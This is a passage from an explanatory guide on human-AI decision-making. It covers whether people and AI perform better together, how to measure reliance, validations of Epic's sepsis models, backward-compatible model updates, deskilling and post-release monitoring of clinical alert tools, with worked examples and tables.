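In the real data, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about whether to require cash bail. The algorithm's decisions alone were generally worse than the judge's, though the researchers could only calculate a range for them because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge had not. These results come from one county and one fairly simple score, but the method is useful elsewhere, for instance to an agency whose caseworkers decide which families to investigate and learn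 much less about the families they don't investigate.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The nurse who got 78 cases right did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model would have done alone. This is a common result. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to average results from different tasks.

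People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, and results were more favourable in tasks where they created something, such as text. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

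That last pattern may arise because people who know a task well can also tell when the AI is wrong. It could also arise because someone who is worse than the AI has to follow it nearly always to match its score, and few people do. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, since researchers didn't assign skill at random. Guo and colleagues' point about Lai and Tan's experiment also applies here. When the AI is far better than the participants, their combined performance can be much worse than the AI's alone but hardly any better.

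The average covers very different experiments, and Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that results for an AI in one role, such as a colleague giving a second opinion, may not transfer to another, such as an alert system. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. Newer models are better at many tasks, so the AI would probably outperform the person more often. If the pattern holds, human-AI combinations will then perform worse than the AI alone more often.

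Later experiments don't suggest that designers have solved the problem. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies up to the end of 2025 and classified the effects of attempts to improve reliance. Seven studies found a positive effect, five found a negative effect, and six found no clear effect. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and they cover reliance rather than whether a person and an AI together perform better than either would alone.

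A design team should therefore include the model alone as a comparison in its own simulation. If nurses using the tool do worse than the tool alone, the team should find out why before it describes their review as a safeguard. The hospital may still have good reasons to keep nurses in charge, such as legal requirements or rare failures that an average doesn't reflect. If rare failures are a reason, the hospital should test whether nurses catch them.

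### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

Sivaraman and colleagues think that researchers on clinical tools focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance (TRAP). They argue that reliance can be partial, since a physician may follow part of a treatment recommendation and drop the rest, or take an idea from it. The AI's task is also often only a small part of the clinician's. Researchers may conclude from an experiment that an AI's wrong diagnosis misled a physician, when on a real ward it could have led her to order a test that revealed the true problem. They add that a tool may play a different role in live work than in the experiment, and that clinicians may find unplanned uses for it, such as explaining a decision to a patient.

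These are good reasons to distrust a reliance score from an artificial task, but reliance can still be measured. For a numerical estimate, the weight of advice measures partial reliance. A team can divide a treatment recommendation into the drug, the dose and the timing, and count right and wrong changes to each. If a wrong diagnosis might prompt a useful test, the simulation should let physicians order tests and should score the patient's outcome. Sivaraman and colleagues don't want to abandon these measures either, and suggest placing the AI within the clinician's whole workflow and measuring progress towards her goals. Reliance on text from language models is harder to measure because the text often has no single right answer, but a team can plant a false statement in a summary and check whether it ends up in the treatment plan.

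Benk and Sokol (2026) go further in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* and argue that calibrating trust is often the wrong goal. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She follows it, finds no trees to shelter her, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her reliance was appropriate by the usual definition, because she followed a correct output. But the length of the path was only one of the things that mattered, and waiting or turning back might have been wiser.

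Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where people know the options and possible consequences, from large-world problems, where they don't. They think trust calibration suits small-world problems. In large-world problems, there may be no correct answer to judge the AI against, and using the AI may even change what the user wants. They propose that AI also help people choose a strategy and work out what the decision is about. They expect the objection that Guo and colleagues have made the idea of appropriate reliance precise, and answer that the framework works only when somebody has already settled the options and the value of each outcome.

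Many decisions are close to small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes can be listed. Examples are whether a nurse should go to a patient now and whether to warn a county about large hail. How serious each kind of error would be is uncertain, but clinicians and forecasters can agree on rough values and check whether different ones would change the result. Without reliance measures for such decisions, a team could not notice that its users follow wrong outputs.

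The objection is stronger for intelligence analysts, who may first have to work out which question to ask. Benk and Sokol would judge such decisions by the process, including whether the analyst framed the problem well and chose a suitable strategy. They admit that this is hard, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. Without evidence that a better process leads to better results, a process measure also has the same weakness as a trust rating. To collect that evidence, a team could have analysts write down their question and the explanations they are considering before and after they see the tool's output. Experts who don't know which version came first could then judge which was better. With a fictional plot like READIT's, the team could check whether the analysts with the better questions were also the ones who found the plot.

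## What changes after release, and how do teams notice?

A test before release covers one version of a tool, a particular group of users and the cases from a few weeks or months. After release, patients and treatments change, developers replace the model, users form new habits, and a data feed can break without an error message. The screen may look the same throughout. Trust that matched the tool at launch can then become too high or too low, even though users have done nothing wrong.

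### When patients and practice differ

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

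The model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 per cent of the total. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Among the cases it caught, 183 patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. The model's AUC, here the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

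Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the moment they recognised it. The Michigan team left out scores generated after a clinician had acted.

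Much of the problem was there from the start rather than developing over time, and hospitals using the model could have found it by checking the scores against their own patients. Hospitals need to repeat this check because clinical practice changes. For example, the first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a hospital that started giving antibiotics earlier would have changed its patients' scores even if their health was the same.

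Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic said 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the old one.

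The new version still behaves very differently from place to place. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A nurse who learned at Emory to treat a score of 30 as unremarkable would seriously misjudge patients at Michigan, where 30 is more than twice the threshold. At these thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the study can't show how well it works in a hospital that skips this step.

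### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Users who work with a tool for long enough learn where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. She has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developers then replace the model with one that is 98 per cent accurate instead of 95, but its errors are among elderly patients.

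Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 patients. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, whose predictions she checks. She catches 40, so she makes 10 wrong decisions. The new model makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients, whose predictions she accepts without checking, so she makes 20 wrong decisions, twice as many as before.

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users' expectations and measure it with a score:

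compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the example, the old model was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so compatibility is 98 per cent. Despite this high score, the doctor does worse, because the score counts new errors the same way whether or not anyone will check for them. A team should therefore also look at where the new errors fall.

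Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect of updates. Online workers decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Always accepting the advice therefore earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

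An update after 75 of the 150 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Players did better when the update only removed errors, for example, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. When it introduced new errors, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their performance later stabilised. Nurses would probably take much longer to adjust, because they may wait days for an outcome, whereas the game gave players immediate feedback and its errors followed a simple rule.

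Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors. When the researchers trained a simple model of hospital deaths on 200 patients and then on 5,000, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40 per cent. Their remedy is to add a penalty during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new model more likely to stay correct on cases the old model got right. On three datasets, covering recidivism, hospital deaths and credit risk, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting updates to individual users. On a ward, two nurses could then see different scores for the same patient, which would make handovers harder.

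A hospital that buys its model may have no say in how the vendor trains it. Before switching to a new version, the hospital can still run the old and new versions on data from the same past patients, list the cases that only the old one got right, and show users any pattern in them. If the new errors occur in the kinds of cases users have stopped checking, users need practice on those cases as well as a notice about the change.

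### How users change

Trust depends on the order of events as well as on the tool's overall record. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Han and Ko in which conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections could partly restore it. Two nurses who see the same 20 alerts in a different order may therefore trust the tool differently.

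Catching other people's mistakes may also do little to increase trust in an AI. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. They trusted the adviser less after an error, but seeing an AI correct the error did not raise their trust in the AI. The participants received advice rather than operating the tool, so nurses who use an alert every day may react differently.

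#### Trust that spreads between colleagues

Much of what a user believes about a tool comes from other people. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) analysed 30 incidents in which American intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI system. "Supradyadic" means beyond the pair of user and machine. Dorton found 27 cases where other people's dealings with the system had affected the user's trust.

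Seventeen of these concerned what happened before use, such as whether fellow analysts had helped develop the system or careless people had labelled its data. In four others, trust depended on whether people who weren't using the AI confirmed its output. One analyst trusted the AI more after another intelligence unit confirmed a threat it had identified. Two people lost trust because colleagues had used outputs that were demonstrably wrong.

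Some of this is sensible, since badly labelled data is a good reason to doubt a model. Dorton concedes that such cases may just be evidence about performance, and that some of the others may not concern trust. The incidents come from people's memories and don't show how often trust spreads this way. But if trust does spread this way, one dramatic failure could change the behaviour of a whole ward, including nurses who never saw it. A team that notices a sudden change in behaviour on one ward should ask what people there have been telling one another.

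#### Does unaided skill decline?

Two of Dorton's participants said that colleagues who depended on AI had lost the knowledge to recognise its errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure such a loss. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. As part of a trial, they used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

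Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the association (odds ratio 0.69). However, the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination, and a change in those reasons could have affected the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

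In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* instead calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen and searched less carefully on days without it. That would call for a reminder or a change of routine, whereas lost skill would call for practice. Three months seems a short time for people with an average of 27 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so a change of habit is at least as plausible as a loss of skill.

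Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a centre used AI for half its examinations, gained 8 points on those and lost 6 on the rest, the average gain would be only about 1 point. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different studies, but it suggests that using AI for only some examinations could cancel much of its benefit.

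### Faults that nobody announces

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

Some time later, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were clearly too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

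They could do this because, besides seeing the score, they had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, notes that these records were correct even where the tool's inputs were not. Workers also had the authority to act on what they found. A worker who saw only the score could not have known that a zero meant a failed query.

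The workers may not have realised that the tool was broken, and may just have responded to a worrying call or a long history, as they would have without it. The study also compares their decisions with the score the tool should have given, which is only an estimate of the risk to the child. Still, the result is unusually good evidence that professionals can resist wrong outputs in live work, because nobody staged the errors and the workers did not know that anybody would study their decisions.

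People don't always correct errors in both directions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that clerical mistakes had made too harsh, but were more likely to accept ones that were too lenient for violent crimes. A hospital should therefore not rely on its nurses to correct faulty scores. It should display the original measurements next to the score and use software to monitor the inputs.

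### A monitoring routine

The table sets out a routine for the ward alert. The triggers are examples, and each team should choose its own before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the results.

| What to track | How | What it can reveal | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and number of alerts | Count missing values, zeros and alerts every day | A broken data feed | Zeros for one blood test double overnight: suspend the affected scores |
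| Calibration by site and patient group | Compare scores with outcomes every month or quarter | Changed patients or practice | A result outside the expected range: investigate, then recalibrate or retrain |
| Overrides, split by whether they were right | Review a sample of overridden and accepted alerts | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Nurses override more than one in ten true alerts: find out why |
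| Response times | Share of true alerts that nurses answer within ten minutes, by shift | Tired users or too few staff | Below nine in ten for two months: reduce alerts or add staff |
| Unaided cases | Nurses judge past patients without the tool twice a year | Declining skill | A clear fall since launch: add practice without the tool |
| Users' reports | One button on the screen, with a reply from the tool's named owner | Problems that nobody predicted | A report of serious harm: review it the same day and suspend the tool if necessary |

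Counting inputs and alerts takes little effort and doesn't require outcomes, so it can reveal a fault like Allegheny County's within a day. Outcomes take longer to arrive, so *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning. For example, if a model predicts 30-day survival, the team can first check how well it predicts five-day survival.

The same paper discusses control charts, a method from manufacturing that separates real changes from chance variation. Suppose 30 per cent of the ward's alerts are normally right and it gets 135 alerts a month. The usual limits are three standard errors either side:

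0.30 ± 3 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 135) = 18% to 42%

The team would notice a fall to 14 per cent at once, but could miss a fall to 22 per cent for months. For a patient group with only 20 alerts a month, the limits run from zero to 61 per cent, so the team has to combine several months of data to learn anything.

Results for small groups are still worth waiting for. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a study of Epic's separate model for children, which covered 166,943 emergency visits in New York. The model caught 36 per cent of the 189 sepsis cases, but only 22 per cent of those among Black children. Of the children it did not flag, 99 per cent did not have sepsis, but that means little because only about one child in 900 had the condition.

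The hospital needs a baseline for unaided cases from before launch, because it can't recreate one afterwards. If each nurse judges 20 past patients, that is too few to assess any one nurse, but 30 nurses would provide 600 judgements, enough to notice a large fall from the baseline across the group. Using past patients is safer than withholding alerts for current ones, since nobody loses the benefit of an alert.

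A reporting button is useful only if somebody responds. One of Dorton's participants didn't know how to reach the developers and talked only to colleagues, who "basically just commiserated". The complaint lowered trust without leading to any improvements.

#### Why an override rate can't be read alone

Hospitals can easily count how often nurses override alerts, and a rising rate looks like falling trust. The table shows 100 alerts at launch and three ways the override rate could rise by the same amount.

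| | True alerts | True alerts overridden | False alerts | False alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 30 | 3 | 70 | 35 | 38% |
| Nurses recognise more false alerts | 30 | 3 | 70 | 43 | 46% |
| Nurses are tired of alerts | 30 | 11 | 70 | 35 | 46% |
| The tool has become less accurate | 10 | 1 | 90 | 45 | 46% |

If nurses are rejecting more alerts because they have learned to recognise false ones, the team should not intervene. If they are rejecting more because they are tired, the team should cut the number of alerts, and if the tool has become less accurate, it should repair the model. A campaign to raise trust would do harm in at least two of these cases. A steady rejection rate is no more reassuring, because nurses could be rejecting more true alerts and fewer false ones.

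To separate overrides of true alerts from overrides of false ones, the team can have clinicians review a random sample of cases without seeing what the nurse decided. The team should also record the nurse's reason for each override, because an override can be right even when the score is accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that risk is only one factor in whether to investigate a family, and that a worker may have good grounds to leave a high-risk report alone if the county has just investigated it.

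#### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

Outcome data also becomes more misleading as the tool becomes more useful. If a nurse responds to a true alert and the patient recovers, the record shows an alert followed by no deterioration, just as it would for a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how such treatment makes a good model look bad.

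The ward alert described earlier fires for 135 of 1,000 patients, including 40 of the 50 who would deteriorate without help. Suppose prompt treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 40.

| | Without treatment prompted by alerts | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate after an alert | 40 | 20 |
| Patients who deteriorate without an alert | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that appear right | 30% | 15% |
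| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is as good as before, but a hospital that took the record at face value might withdraw a tool that had just saved 20 patients from getting worse. Ansari and colleagues correct the figure by estimating how much the tool has changed the overall rate of deterioration:

true share right = recorded share right − (change in rate of deterioration ÷ share of patients with an alert)

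Here the rate fell from 5 to 3 per cent and 13.5 per cent of patients had an alert, so the corrected share is 0.15 + (0.02 ÷ 0.135), or about 30 per cent.

It is hard to know how much the tool changed the ward's rate, because the rate could have fallen for other reasons. Ansari and colleagues estimate the change from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it. Their method requires the team to have measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which the team can never confirm. The method worked well in simulations, but they did not test it on a live ward. It also assumes that the tool affects care only through its alerts. If nurses take fewer precautions when no alert sounds, patients without alerts will deteriorate more often, and the correction will be wrong.

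The most direct solution is to withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding alerts becomes hard to justify once clinicians depend on the tool. A hospital would do better to collect this data during a staged introduction, when some wards don't have the alert yet.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 validation of Epic's model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so help its own prediction count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed the same after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

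#### Repair, retrain or withdraw

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If scores are too high or too low but still separate sicker patients from healthier ones, recalibration is enough. If the scores no longer separate the two groups, the model needs retraining. If a data feed has failed, the team should switch off the affected scores until the feed works again. The team should withdraw the tool if nurses make worse decisions with it than without it and no repair is expected soon, even if its statistics look good. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* likewise recommends that monitoring cover practical usefulness and clinical impact, and that teams plan for a model's replacement.

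Retraining is itself an update, so it can introduce errors where users don't expect them. It can also make the model underestimate risk, because the new records include the effect of treatment. In the example, 15 per cent of patients with an alert deteriorated, because nurses had treated others in time. A model trained on those records would give similar patients a risk of about 15 per cent instead of 30. If the ward's threshold were 20 per cent, these patients would no longer trigger the alerts that had led nurses to treat earlier patients in time.
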